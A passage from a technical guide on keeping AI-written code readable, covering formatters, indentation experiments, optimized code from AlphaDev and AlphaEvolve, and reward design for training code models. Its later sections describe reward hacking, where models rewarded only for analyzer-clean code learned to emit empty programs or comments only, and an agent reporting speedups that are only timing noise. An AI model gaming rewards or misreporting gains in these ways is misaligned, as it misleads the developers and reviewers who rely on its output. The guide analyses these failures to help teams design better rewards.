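Code review also shows where such comments are missing. In *Comments on Comments*, Rao and Tsay (2022) studied 700,000 review remarks from GitHub projects to learn what reviewers write about documentation. Reviewers most often wanted something clarified, and many proposed the exact wording for the new comment. When a reviewer has to ask why an agent's code does something, whoever knows the answer should add it as a comment. If nobody knows, the agent shouldn't guess, because a comment like "Reason unknown, present since the first version" is more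 useful to the next reader.

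## Standardizing layout and style

Layout arranges code on the screen but, unlike names and comments, adds no information to it. It is the easiest part of a coding standard to enforce, because a formatter can impose it without changing what the program does. Style is harder to standardize. It covers the choices that remain once the layout is fixed, such as which library to use, how to report errors and where new code belongs.

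### What a formatter can settle

Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *A Systematic Literature Review on the Impact of Formatting Elements*. They say visual features, such as spacing and line breaks, affect how easily people pick out the parts of a program, while features such as constructions and idioms affect how easily people understand it.

Suppose a web shop has its own module, `api`, for requesting data from its server, and an agent writes a new page without using it:

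```javascript
// The project's usual way
const customer = await api.get("/customers/" + id);

// The agent's version
const response = await fetch("/customers/" + id);
const customer = await response.json();
```

A formatter leaves both versions unchanged because both already follow its layout rules. But if `api.get` also renews expired logins, the agent's page will fail for some customers. Even if the page works, the next reader will wonder whether the agent had a reason to avoid `api`.

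| Choice | Example | How a team can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | indentation, spaces, line breaks | formatter |
| Permitted functions and libraries | server requests only through `api` | linter rule |
| Structure and idiom | where new code goes, how it reports errors | instructions, example files and review |

For the second row, ESLint's rule `no-restricted-globals` can report every direct use of `fetch`, with a message that names `api.get` as the replacement. The team has to exempt the `api` module.

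### Experiments on indentation

Indentation is the space at the start of a line that shows which block the line belongs to. In *Program Indentation and Comprehensibility* (1983), Miara, Musselman and colleagues quizzed 86 people from university programming classes on a Pascal program indented by zero, two, four or six spaces. People did best with two to four. Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Indentation* (2019) with short Java programs and an eye tracker, and found no reliable effect on correct answers, time, perceived difficulty or eye movements. In *Indentation in Source Code* (2023), Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues found that people needed 179% more time when the code had no indentation.

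| | Miara and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues | Morzeck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 86 | 22, mostly students | 10 students, 10 professionals |
| Code | one Pascal program, 102 statements | four Java programs, 17 lines each | 12 Java programs, 48 lines each |
| Task | answer a quiz | work out the output | work out the output |
| No indentation | fewest correct answers | 95 seconds, 73% correct | 134 seconds |
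| With indentation | most correct answers with two spaces | 93 seconds, 77% correct (four spaces) | 48 seconds |

Sample size can't explain the gap between the last two columns. Bauer and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 304 participants to detect a small effect, but 22 people would have been enough to reveal one that nearly triples reading time. The code they had to read is a better explanation. Morzeck's programs consisted of nested conditions like these:

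```java
if (a == 7) {
  if (b == 3) {
    print("K");
  } else if (b == 9) {
    print("R");
  }
} else if (b == 5) {
  print("T");
}
```

If `a` is 4, a reader can jump from the first line to the next one at the same depth and skip five lines. Without indentation, the reader has to match the braces to find out where to continue. Morzeck's times fit this explanation. With indentation, people took 60 seconds on average when they had to check every condition and 39 seconds when they could skip whole blocks. Without it, they took about 145 seconds in both cases. (These figures don't quite match the paper's overall average of 134 seconds for code without indentation.)

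Bauer's programs contained loops, so participants had to trace the same few lines repeatedly while tracking changing values. That probably took far more effort than finding the end of a block in a 17-line program. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that an indentation experiment needs a task that depends on the block structure, or it will wrongly suggest that indentation doesn't matter.

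Two older experiments that Miara and colleagues describe support the same explanation. Krall and Harris gave beginners a Cobol program with nested conditions, and indentation clearly improved their quiz results. Krall later found a similar benefit for professional programmers. But when participants had to reproduce the program from memory, indentation made no significant difference.

The 179% figure is probably too high for everyday work. Morzeck and colleagues timed participants until they gave the correct answer, so every mistake added time. They also expect smaller effects in industrial code, where names and algorithms take up more of the reader's attention. For a reviewer, indentation should matter most in deeply nested functions, which cognitive complexity also penalizes.

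Indentation can do more harm when it is wrong than when it is missing:

```java
if (order.isPaid())
    pack(order);
    ship(order);
```

This code ships every order, paid or not, because without braces only the first line after the condition belongs to it. The odds ratio of 56 in Langhout and Aniche's Java experiment came from this kind of code. When braces marked the end of the block, the misleading indentation no longer had a significant effect on people's answers, although 72.7% of them still found it confusing. A formatter would move `ship(order);` to the left, level with the `if`, which doesn't fix the bug but lets a reviewer see it. A formatter can't help in this way in Python, because indentation determines which lines belong to the condition.

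### Other layout rules

Oliveira and colleagues found only 15 papers that compared layouts with human readers. These papers made 27 comparisons, of which 17 found a significant difference, sometimes in opposite directions. The evidence for several common rules consists only of opinions:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Lines of at most 80 characters | preferred in one survey of 62 people, mostly students |
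| One statement per line | preferred in two studies, no clear preference in a third |
| Opening brace on its own line | preferred in two studies |
| Blank lines between related instructions | no clear preference |
| Spaces around operators | rated unimportant by programming teachers |

Well-known style guides contradict some of these preferences and each other. Airbnb's JavaScript guide puts the opening brace on the same line as the statement. The Linux kernel's guide requires indentation of eight spaces and argues against two or four. The guides for Python and the Linux kernel limit lines to 80 characters, while Google's Java guide and Airbnb's allow 100.

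Because the evidence is so limited, a team loses little by using the default settings of the usual formatter for its language. Models were probably also trained on a lot of code in that layout, so the formatter should have less to correct.

### Whether uniformity helps by itself

A common argument for a formatter is that any consistent layout is better than a mixture. None of the experiments in Oliveira's review tested this directly, for example by comparing people who read several files in one layout with people who read the same files in different layouts. Each of Bauer's participants read four programs with four different indentations, but no group read all four in the same layout, so the experiment can't show whether switching slowed people down.

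The closest evidence concerns irregular layout within a program. In *A Look at Programmers Communicating through Program Indentation*, Furman and colleagues (2002) had 42 programmers read Pascal programs one line at a time, with normal, random or no indentation. According to Oliveira's review, people spent longer on each line when the indentation was random than when it was normal or absent. The review is inconsistent on whether random indentation led to more wrong answers.

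Albayrak and Davenport had 88 first-year students look for bugs in about 100 lines of Java. According to Morzeck and colleagues, students whose version contained indentation mistakes found about a quarter fewer bugs. That is a substantial loss for a reviewer, but the cause is unclear because Albayrak and Davenport published neither the code nor the bugs. The indentation may have hidden particular bugs or made the whole program harder to read.

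By contrast, Siegmund and colleagues scanned the brains of 11 people and found no significant difference in activity between code with a normal layout and code with irregular indentation and oddly placed line breaks. The participants only had to recognize what small programs did, and 11 people are too few to rule out a difference.

Inconsistency may hurt experienced readers more than novices. Bauer and colleagues cite a study by Soloway and Ehrlich in which experts performed worse when code violated their expectations. Most of Bauer's participants were students, who may not yet have had firm expectations about layout.

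Uniform layout has a more certain benefit in code review. If an agent fixes one line in a 400-line file and also changes the indentation from four spaces to two, the review tool may show most of the file as changed. Many tools can hide spacing changes, but they still show lines the agent has broken in different places. Such reformatting also makes conflicts more likely when two people edit the same file. A formatter prevents both problems, whatever layout it imposes.

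### How layout affects models

Models seem to need layout less than people do. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, had ten models fill in missing parts of Java, C++, C# and Python programs, both with normal layout and with all unnecessary spaces, indentation and line breaks removed. On average, removing them hardly affected the results. DeepSeek-V3 solved 79.1% of the tasks with normal layout and 80.0% without it.

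Removing layout reduced the code's token count by 24.5%. The reduction was smaller in a sample of 100,000 ordinary files per language, at 14.7% for Java, 13.2% for C++ and C#, and only 4.0% for Python, which needs its indentation and most of its line breaks. Providers charge by the token, and at the price Pan and colleagues give for GPT-4o, $2.50 per million input tokens, a 14.7% reduction on 100,000 tokens of Java saves about 4 cents.

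One proposed tool removes the layout from code before a model reads it and restores the layout before people read it. Each conversion takes 76 milliseconds on average. If a coding agent used the tool, however, a linter's messages would refer to line numbers that no longer match the text the model sees.

Partly removing the layout was riskier than removing all of it. When the researchers took out only the indentation, only the spaces or only the line breaks, Gemini 1.5 did significantly worse, while the performance of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4 hardly changed. These models are now old, and filling in a gap is a much smaller task than an agent's usual work.

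### Instructions or a formatter

Pan's experiment also suggests that a model won't reliably copy the layout of the code around it. When the input had no layout, the models still wrote their answers in a conventional one, and their output had only 2.9% fewer tokens. An agent may therefore indent with four spaces in a project that uses two, although the experiment compared only normal layout with none.

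Explicitly asking for code without unnecessary layout worked with GPT-4o but not with Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o's output shrank by an average of 27.2% in Java, C++ and C#, and its answers stayed about as accurate. Gemini 1.5 removed spaces and line breaks that the languages require, and its share of correct C++ solutions fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. A request for ordinary two-space indentation is much easier to follow, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. Still, a formatter gives the same result every time, takes almost no compute, and doesn't distract the model from its task.

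A team can apply a formatter to an agent's code in four steps:

1. Reformat the whole project once, in a change that contains nothing else. Git's `blame` command, which shows who last changed each line, can skip this change if the team lists it in a file.
2. Run the formatter each time the agent finishes a round of edits, before the linter and the tests. Many agents edit a file by quoting the exact text they want to replace. If the formatter changes that text in the meantime, the agent has to read the file again.
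3. Run the formatter again at the merge gate, in a mode that reports differences without changing anything.
4. Remove layout rules from the agent's instruction file, where *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* often found them.

Running the formatter before the linter also keeps an agent from getting a function under a length limit by putting several statements on one line. Most formatters put each statement back on its own line, so the linter counts the function's real length.

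The instruction file can then concentrate on style:

```text
Server requests: use api.get and api.post, as in orders/list.js.
Errors: throw ShopError with a message the customer can understand.
New pages: follow the structure of pages/returns.js.
Layout: run "npm run format". Do not adjust it by hand.
```

A formatter can't enforce any of the first three rules, and two of them point to a file that the agent can imitate. If the agent often breaks one of these rules, the team can try to turn it into a linter rule, as with `fetch`.

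To find out how well an agent follows instructions without help, a team can turn off the formatter for ten tasks and count the lines it would have changed. A reviewer can then check the code from the same tasks and count violations of the style rules in the file. The two counts should stay separate, because an agent that gets the layout right every time may still ignore `api`.

### Trust in neat code

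Tidy layout may also lead reviewers to trust code more than they should. Before formatters and agents were common, messy code could be a sign that the author had been in a hurry, and a reviewer might have looked at it more carefully. A formatter removes this sign without making the code more correct, and agents usually produce neat code anyway. This is conjecture, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

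In two studies, the code's appearance affected people's impressions more than its quality or their performance justified. Morzeck's participants rated tasks as less demanding when the code had braces, with an average of 8.3 instead of 9.3 on a scale from 1 to 20, but braces didn't make them significantly faster. Börstler and Paech found that even poor comments can make code seem more readable.

A team can test whether neat formatting makes its reviewers miss bugs. It plants one bug in each of 20 small changes, then makes an untidy copy of each with uneven spaces around operators and inconsistent blank lines, but correct indentation. Each reviewer sees ten neat changes and ten untidy ones, and a second reviewer sees the opposite version of each. If reviewers miss more bugs in the neat versions, the team can require them to trace one input through the code before they approve any change. Leaving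 the code messy isn't a good remedy, since students in Albayrak and Davenport's study found fewer bugs in badly indented code.

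## Keeping fast code readable

Clear names, comments and layout barely affect how fast a program runs, so a team can insist on them even in fast code. In low-level optimization, however, the version of a few lines that runs fastest is sometimes much harder to read than the obvious one.

### Why speed and clarity conflict

Faster code can also be clearer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, describe a contest solution that looks for whole numbers *x* and *y* with *ax* + *by* = *c*. It tries up to 10,000 values of each, which can take nearly 100 million steps. But each *x* leaves only one possible *y*, so the search can be done in a single loop of at most 10,001 steps, which makes the code shorter, clearer and far faster.

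The conflict begins when the method is already good and the remaining gains come from fitting the code to the hardware:

| Technique | Why it is faster | What it costs the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Manual memory layout, such as keeping all prices in one block and all names in another | The processor loads only the data it needs. | The parts of one product are no longer together. |
| Vector instructions | One instruction handles several numbers at once. | The code uses processor-specific commands such as `_mm256_add_ps`. |
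| Unrolled loops, which repeat the body several times per pass | The program tests less often whether to continue. | The same step appears several times, and leftover items need separate code. |
| Removed safety checks | The program does less work. | The reader has to find out what makes the check unnecessary. |

Compilers apply many of these techniques automatically, so programmers need to do so by hand only where the compiler can't determine that a change is safe or worthwhile.

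A small loop shows the problem. Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data, splits a whole number into bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255. A byte of 128 or more means that another byte follows. The number 300 becomes the bytes 172 and 2, because (172 − 128) + 2 × 128 = 300. Here are a plain decoder and a fast one in C:

```c
unsigned read_number(const unsigned char *p) {
  unsigned value = 0;
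  unsigned place = 1;
  while (*p >= 128) {
    value = value + (*p - 128) * place;
    place = place * 128;
    p = p + 1;
  }
  return value + *p * place;
}

unsigned read_number_fast(const unsigned char *p) {
  unsigned more = p[0] >> 7;
  return p[0] + more * ((p[1] - 1) * 128);
}
```

A processor guesses whether a loop will continue and loses time when it guesses wrong. The fast version avoids this delay because it has no loop. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a decoder without branches took about a third as long as the best human-written one (97,184 against 295,358 on the paper's latency measure). The two-line function above is similar to that decoder but simpler, and its speedup would depend on the machine and the data.

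The fast version also has two hidden conditions. It always reads a second byte, even if the number ends with the first and no more data exists. It also works only up to 32,767. For 32,768, it returns 16,384. A sensible test might not reveal the upper limit, because the function correctly decodes 16,384, the first number that needs three bytes. The marker in the second byte happens to add exactly what the ignored third byte would have contributed.

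A complexity limit can't keep the code readable here, because the fast version scores lower than the plain one on both cyclomatic complexity (1 versus 2) and cognitive complexity (0 versus 1).

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

The branch-free decoder came from AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that predates today's coding agents. Unlike a language model that edits source code, AlphaDev builds a program one processor instruction at a time, as if choosing moves in a game, and earns points for correctness and speed.

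AlphaDev's best-known results are routines for sorting a few numbers, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly. It sorted three numbers with 17 instructions, where the best human version needed 18, and five numbers with 42 instead of 46. One saving, which Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move, replaces min(A, B, C) with min(A, B), which is safe because an earlier step ensures that B is at most C.

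A reader who sees only the shortened step can't tell that it depends on the earlier one. With A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3, the step returns 1, 2, 3. With A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, which the earlier step rules out, it would return 2, 3, 2 and lose the 1. If an agent later removed the earlier step or reused the shortened one elsewhere, the program could lose data without raising an error.

The output was assembly, a written form of processor instructions that few programmers read, so Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines into C++ before submitting them to a widely used standard library. To sort five numbers, they chose a version with 43 instructions over one with 42 because it led to more efficient C++. Sorting became up to 70% faster for five elements, but only about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000. Maintainers can read the C++ partly because people translated the routines and worked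 out why each trick is safe.

### Reading what AlphaEvolve writes

One argument for letting AI search through source code, instead of training a neural network to do the task, is that the result is a program people can read. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is the main test case. Language models propose edits to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the better ones become the starting point for further edits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report results that differ widely in how much a person can read:

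| Task | Result | What AlphaEvolve changed |
|---|---|---|
| Assign computing jobs to machines | recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | a short scoring formula |
| Split large matrix multiplications into blocks | kernel 23% faster on average | the rules for choosing block sizes |
| Speed up FlashAttention, a core step in language models | kernel 32% faster | code generated by a compiler |
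| Multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | the program that searches for methods |

The job-scheduling formula best supports the argument. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the same for memory, the score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*). A job that would take half of each gets −3, while one that would take 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory gets about −10.1. A reader can check by hand that the formula gives higher scores to machines where the job would use both resources evenly. Google chose it over a neural network partly because engineers could interpret and debug it. But even this code has misleading names, because it calls the shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, although a residual is normally what is left over.

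The FlashAttention result shows that code in text form can still be unreadable. Novikov and colleagues write that the compiler's format is meant for debugging, not direct editing. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that human engineers typically don't modify such low-level instructions. To check correctness, the system compared every proposed change with the original code on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

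The matrix search program falls in between. Its changes took 15 rounds of edits and introduced 11 new numerical settings, most of them with comments. A specialist can understand each piece, but a reader can't tell which pieces the result depends on. One comment describes the program's starting values as smaller and the next describes them as slightly increased, while the code multiplies them by 0.2. One of these comments may be left over from an earlier round.

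For a mathematical result, it may not matter that the code is hard to read. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a later search whose result the researchers rechecked separately, using exact fractions to rule out rounding errors. Anyone who trusts that check can ignore the evolved program. But engineers who have to adapt a kernel to new hardware need to understand its code.

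Evolved programs don't necessarily become much longer. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, median growth was 4 to 16 lines, and 35.6% to 45.2% of accepted edits left the program the same size or made it smaller. Longer programs scored no better on one task and slightly better on two others.

Some projects take extra steps to make evolved code readable. *DiSciPLE* (2025), which evolves programs for scientific discovery, passes each program through a critic and a simplification step before scoring it. *EvoDuet* (2026) prints eleven evolved programs in full, with a short explanation of each design. *EvoMaestro* (2026) is motivated by the concern that experts may need help connecting ideas with the evolved code. AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade a program's simplicity and count the grade in the score, although programs could then evolve to earn high grades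 without being simpler (the Goodhart effect).

None of this measures whether people understand the result. Kadam reviewed AlphaEvolve and its open successors and found no study that scored evolved code for readability or maintainability. Among feedback loops that make code faster, only SysLLMatic checked maintainability. This gap matters more each year because systems such as *K-Search* (2026) and *KernelBrain* (2026) now search for fast GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Searching through source code produced something people can read in the case of the scheduling formula, but it is doubtful that it does so for compiler output, and nobody has tested this for most other evolved code.

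### Speed-ups that are only noise

A team can also give up readability for a speedup that is only measurement noise. Other programs, file access and the operating system all affect running time, so the same code rarely takes the same time twice. When Yang and colleagues ran contest solutions five times each, running time varied by 12% on average, while the number of instructions the processor executed varied by 0.03%. They attribute the variation in running time mainly to reading large input files, so the 12% doesn't apply to all software.

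Suppose a program's timing follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12%. An agent writes 20 versions, all exactly as fast as the original, times each once and keeps the one with the fastest time. On average, that version will seem about 22% faster than it is, because the best of 20 draws lies about 1.87 standard deviations from the mean. The agent can then report a speedup that isn't real, and the team merges code that is harder to read and no faster. If the agent compared instruction counts instead, the same selection would produce an apparent gain of less than 0.1%.

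Published benchmarks have this problem too. Kadam cites a study that reran 1,538 tasks 30 times each and found that only 6.11% of the solutions presented as fast were significantly faster than the ordinary ones on the supplied tests. Small inputs probably explain part of this. Yang and colleagues point out that rewriting a recursive Fibonacci function as a loop hardly affects the time needed to compute the 3rd number in the sequence, but makes computing the 40th about a million times faster. Another team replayed human experts' own speed-ups on four types of machine. The speed-ups met the benchmark's criteria every time in only 39 of 102 tasks on one benchmark and 11 of 140 on another, compared with 411 of 498 on a third.

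In Kadam's comparison, about half of the techniques for efficient code improved running time without lowering the instruction count. Some of those gains may be noise, but others may be real, because a better memory layout can cut the time a processor spends waiting without changing how many instructions it executes. A change meant to help in this way needs repeated timing. Mankowitz and colleagues timed their final routines on 100 machines and used the fifth percentile, because disturbances far more often slow a program down than speed it up.

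### Adding fast code step by step

Before optimizing anything, the team should profile the program to measure where it spends its time. AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speed-up shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the total. A 1% saving was worth the effort at Google's scale, but most programs don't run on thousands of expensive chips. The agent should also get a detailed profile. In one experiment that Kadam cites, a model given only total time and memory made its code 51.9% slower, while line-by-line figures helped it make the code 9.6% faster.

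The next step is to confine the fast code to a small area, ideally one function that callers use like the plain version. AlphaEvolve, for instance, changes only the blocks that engineers mark. It is safer still to choose an area where mistakes waste time but can't produce wrong results. For example, the block-size rules affect only how the kernel divides its work, and the scheduling formula only ranks machines that another program has already found suitable.

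Halide, a language for image processing that Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and colleagues introduced in 2012, builds this separation into the code. The programmer writes the algorithm, which defines the result, apart from the schedule, which defines how to compute it. This example smooths an image by averaging each pixel with its neighbors, first across and then down:

```cpp
// Algorithm
across(x, y) = (in(x-1, y) + in(x, y) + in(x+1, y)) / 3;
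smooth(x, y) = (across(x, y-1) + across(x, y) + across(x, y+1)) / 3;

// Schedule
smooth.tile(x, y, xi, yi, 256, 32).vectorize(xi, 8).parallel(y);
across.compute_at(smooth, x).vectorize(x, 8);
```

The schedule divides the image into tiles of 256 by 32 pixels, handles eight pixels at a time, and spreads the rows of tiles over several processor cores. It computes `across` separately for each tile so that the values are still in cache when `smooth` needs them. In ordinary C++, all of these decisions would be mixed into one set of nested loops. In Halide, someone who wants to know what happens to a pixel only has to read two lines. A team could let an agent rewrite only the schedule, since a schedule normally affects speed and memory use but not the result. This works best for regular calculations on images and other arrays, and would do little for the number decoder.

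Where the fast code does affect the result, the team should keep the plain version as a reference and compare the two automatically. For `read_number_fast`, a short test covers every possible input up to its limit:

```c
unsigned char bytes[3] = {0, 0, 1};
for (int a = 0; a < 256; a++) {
  for (int b = 0; b < 256; b++) {
    bytes[0] = a;
    bytes[1] = b;
    assert(read_number_fast(bytes) == read_number(bytes));
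  }
}
```

These 65,536 comparisons amount to a proof for numbers up to 32,767, if the reference is right. The test can't detect the extra byte that the function reads, so that read needs a separate check, such as a tool that reports invalid memory access. Most functions have too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers usually use random inputs plus known boundary cases. A formal proof or expert review should follow if an error would be serious. AlphaDev's designers tested the three-number sort on every possible ordering, but for the number decoder they rewarded correct results on 80 typical inputs. Tests of decimal calculations need an agreed tolerance, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

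Finally, the author should record why each trick is there, including its conditions and the evidence for it:

```c
/* Same result as read_number for numbers up to 32,767.
   Why: no loop, so the processor has nothing to guess.
   Needs: 2 readable bytes at p, even for a 1-byte number.
   Trick: the "- 1" removes the 128 that marks p[0].
   Check: test_read_number.c compares every input up to the limit.
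   Remove if: bench_import.c shows a gain below 5%. */
```

The last line lets the next developer delete the function. New hardware or a better compiler can make a trick useless, and a team that reruns its benchmarks after each upgrade can notice this and go back to the plain version. An agent that later works on the file also needs the comment, or it may "simplify" the function or call it with larger numbers. The limits of a language subset still apply, so the team needs to record an exception for any check that the fast code leaves out.

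## Training models to write readable code

Training changes the model itself, whereas linters, gates and comment rules act on code that a model has written or is about to write. Only the model's developer, or a team that can adjust an open model, can train it.

### How a quality signal enters training

During training, software adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely the model is to write each next fragment. Developers can use three methods to make clean code more likely:

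1. Cleaned data. The developer filters or rewrites the example code, and the model learns to imitate what remains. For phi-1, a small code model, developers had GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 files, then trained a classifier on the ratings to filter code from the web, according to Kadam.
2. Preference pairs. The developer supplies two solutions to the same task, and training makes the better one more likely and the other less likely. Both might pass the tests, but one has two linter findings and the other seven.
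3. Reinforcement learning. The model writes its own solutions, software gives each a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. The reward can come from analyzers, tests, an LLM judge or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which code people prefer.

Developers using the first method often check the quality of the training data but then measure only whether the model's own code works. The good and bad programs in a pair may differ by a single type annotation in 100 lines, so most of the training signal falls on code unrelated to the difference. Some security methods therefore train only on the parts that differ. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) similarly uses the linter Ruff to assign rewards to individual fragments instead of giving the whole program one score.

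Reinforcement learning doesn't need good examples, because the model explores by itself. This exploration also makes it the method most prone to the Goodhart effect, since the model can find high-scoring code that no developer had in mind.

### Why a quality-only reward produces empty programs

A common reward is a weighted sum of quality and correctness:

reward = *α* × quality + (1 − *α*) × correctness

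Suppose quality is 1 if an analyzer finds no problems and 0 otherwise, and correctness is the share of tests passed. If *α* is 1, only quality counts. The last column of the table uses a different rule, which gives half a point for correctness and adds the half point for quality only when every test passes.

| Program | Quality | Correctness | Quality only (*α* = 1) | Equal weights (*α* = 0.5) | Quality counts only after all tests pass |
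|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Passes half the tests, no findings | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Passes all tests, one missing type annotation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passes all tests, no findings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward measures only code quality, an empty program scores as well as a perfect one because the analyzer has nothing to report. The empty program also scores higher than a working program with a missing annotation, and it is far easier to write.

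GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model write a group of solutions to the same task and scores each one as (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation. If one of four solutions is empty and each of the others has a finding, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The empty program scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the empty program more likely in the next round, where it is reinforced again.

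Equal weights only partly solve this, because the empty program still gets the same reward as the working one with a missing annotation. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends filtering for correctness first and using preferences only for secondary goals. Its example is Posterior-GRPO, which rewards a model's reasoning only when the resulting code runs correctly. The table's last column applies the same idea to quality.

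### REAL

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this collapse in early experiments. A model rewarded only for quality learned to write empty code or only comments. The researchers then built REAL, which uses the weighted sum above with equal weights and gives −1 to any program that doesn't run.

REAL uses two kinds of detector. For security, it uses a custom analysis to check whether text from a user can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without passing through a safety step. For maintainability, it uses the type checker mypy, which here also reports missing annotations. A single finding of either kind sets the quality reward to 0.

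Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder were trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the model from its previous version. The table shows results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on 519 Python problems it hadn't trained on.

| Training | Passed all tests | Passed mypy | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| None, but the prompt asks for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
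| Imitating clean solutions | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reward for tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward for mypy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| REAL (both rewards) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The combined reward did best overall and, for this model, did not reduce correctness compared with rewarding tests alone. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt barely helped.

The quality-only reward reduced correctness far more in the smallest model than in the largest. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, wrote programs that passed mypy 99.8% of the time, but the share that passed the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The largest model's test pass rate fell by only 2.5 points. Empty or trivial code may be much easier for a weak model to produce than code that is both typed and correct, while a strong model can often add types to a solution it can already produce.

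Rewarding only tests can also make code less secure. On 85 database tasks, it raised the share of the largest model's programs that passed the tests from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the share without a detected security problem fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. Code that pastes a user's text straight into a query can pass the same tests as safe code, so the reward did not favor safe code. With both rewards, every program passed the security check and 85.9% passed the tests.

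These results show that a model can learn to satisfy a detector without giving up correctness. They are weaker evidence about readability, because Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same detectors they used for the reward. The "maintainability" score is a type check on short, self-contained problems, and by default mypy passes programs that use `Any`, which gives a reader no information about types. So the jump from 15.8% to 92.3% doesn't show that people would find the code easier to follow.

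### A broader reward and a check by people

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a much broader quality measure and asked people about the results. Their library combines existing tools, including Pylint for style, Radon for complexity, Vulture for unused code, Bandit for security and mypy for types, with checks of their own. Each finding adds 0.5, 1, 2.5, 5 or 10 points to a total *W*, depending on its severity. The reward for a program is:

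- quality = 1 ÷ (1 + *W*)
- reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Format is a check that the answer contains one properly marked block of code. With these weights, an empty program can earn more than a working one. If the tools find nothing in an empty block, it earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while a program that passes every test but has one medium finding (*W* = 2.5) earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.64.

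The researchers trained three small models on 200 Python problems generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with control models trained without the quality reward. The table shows averages on problems held back from training.

| Model | Quality score: control → quality reward | Tests passed: control → quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
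| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

The models didn't collapse into writing empty programs, and the Qwen model even became more correct. But OLMo, the smallest, became less correct as its code quality improved, a bad trade that the reward encouraged. The loss in correctness lowered its reward by 0.3 × 0.088 ≈ 0.026 points, while the gain in quality raised it by 0.5 × 0.073 ≈ 0.037. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that the quality reward caused no loss of correctness, but this is true of only two of the three models.

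To test whether the Qwen model had merely learned to score well on the tools, human evaluators compared pairs of solutions to the same problem, one from the control model and one from the model trained with the quality reward. They saw each pair in random order, without knowing which model wrote which solution. They judged the quality-trained model's code better in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval: 71.6% to 84.3%). In a published example, that model's code has no unused import, states its types and handles an empty list at the start.

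This is stronger evidence than REAL's because the evaluators judged the code without using the tools. It still measures opinion, since evaluators could see types and tidy structure at a glance and didn't have to predict an output or find a bug. The check also covered only Qwen, the model whose correctness had improved most, so some evaluators may have preferred its code because it worked.

### Other rewards and how models exploit them

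A linter can be a useful reward even for a developer who cares only about correctness. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared five rewards: whether the answer contained code, whether the code was grammatical, its Pylint score, its similarity to a reference solution, and its test results. They trained diffusion models, which write a rough version of the whole program and refine it in steps instead of writing from left to right. For a model called DiffuCoder, each reward used alone gave these shares of solved problems:

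| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| Code present | 65.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% |
| Grammar | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% |
| Pylint | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% |
| Similarity | 65.7% | 60.2% | 13.8% |

Ouyang and colleagues explain that almost every early solution to a hard problem fails its tests, so the test reward stays near zero and the model can't learn from it. Pylint's score still distinguishes a program that uses an undefined name from one that doesn't. The advantage of using Pylint's score was clear only on HumanEval, and it was smaller for a second model. The researchers didn't measure readability, so it is unclear whether the higher Pylint scores came with clearer code.

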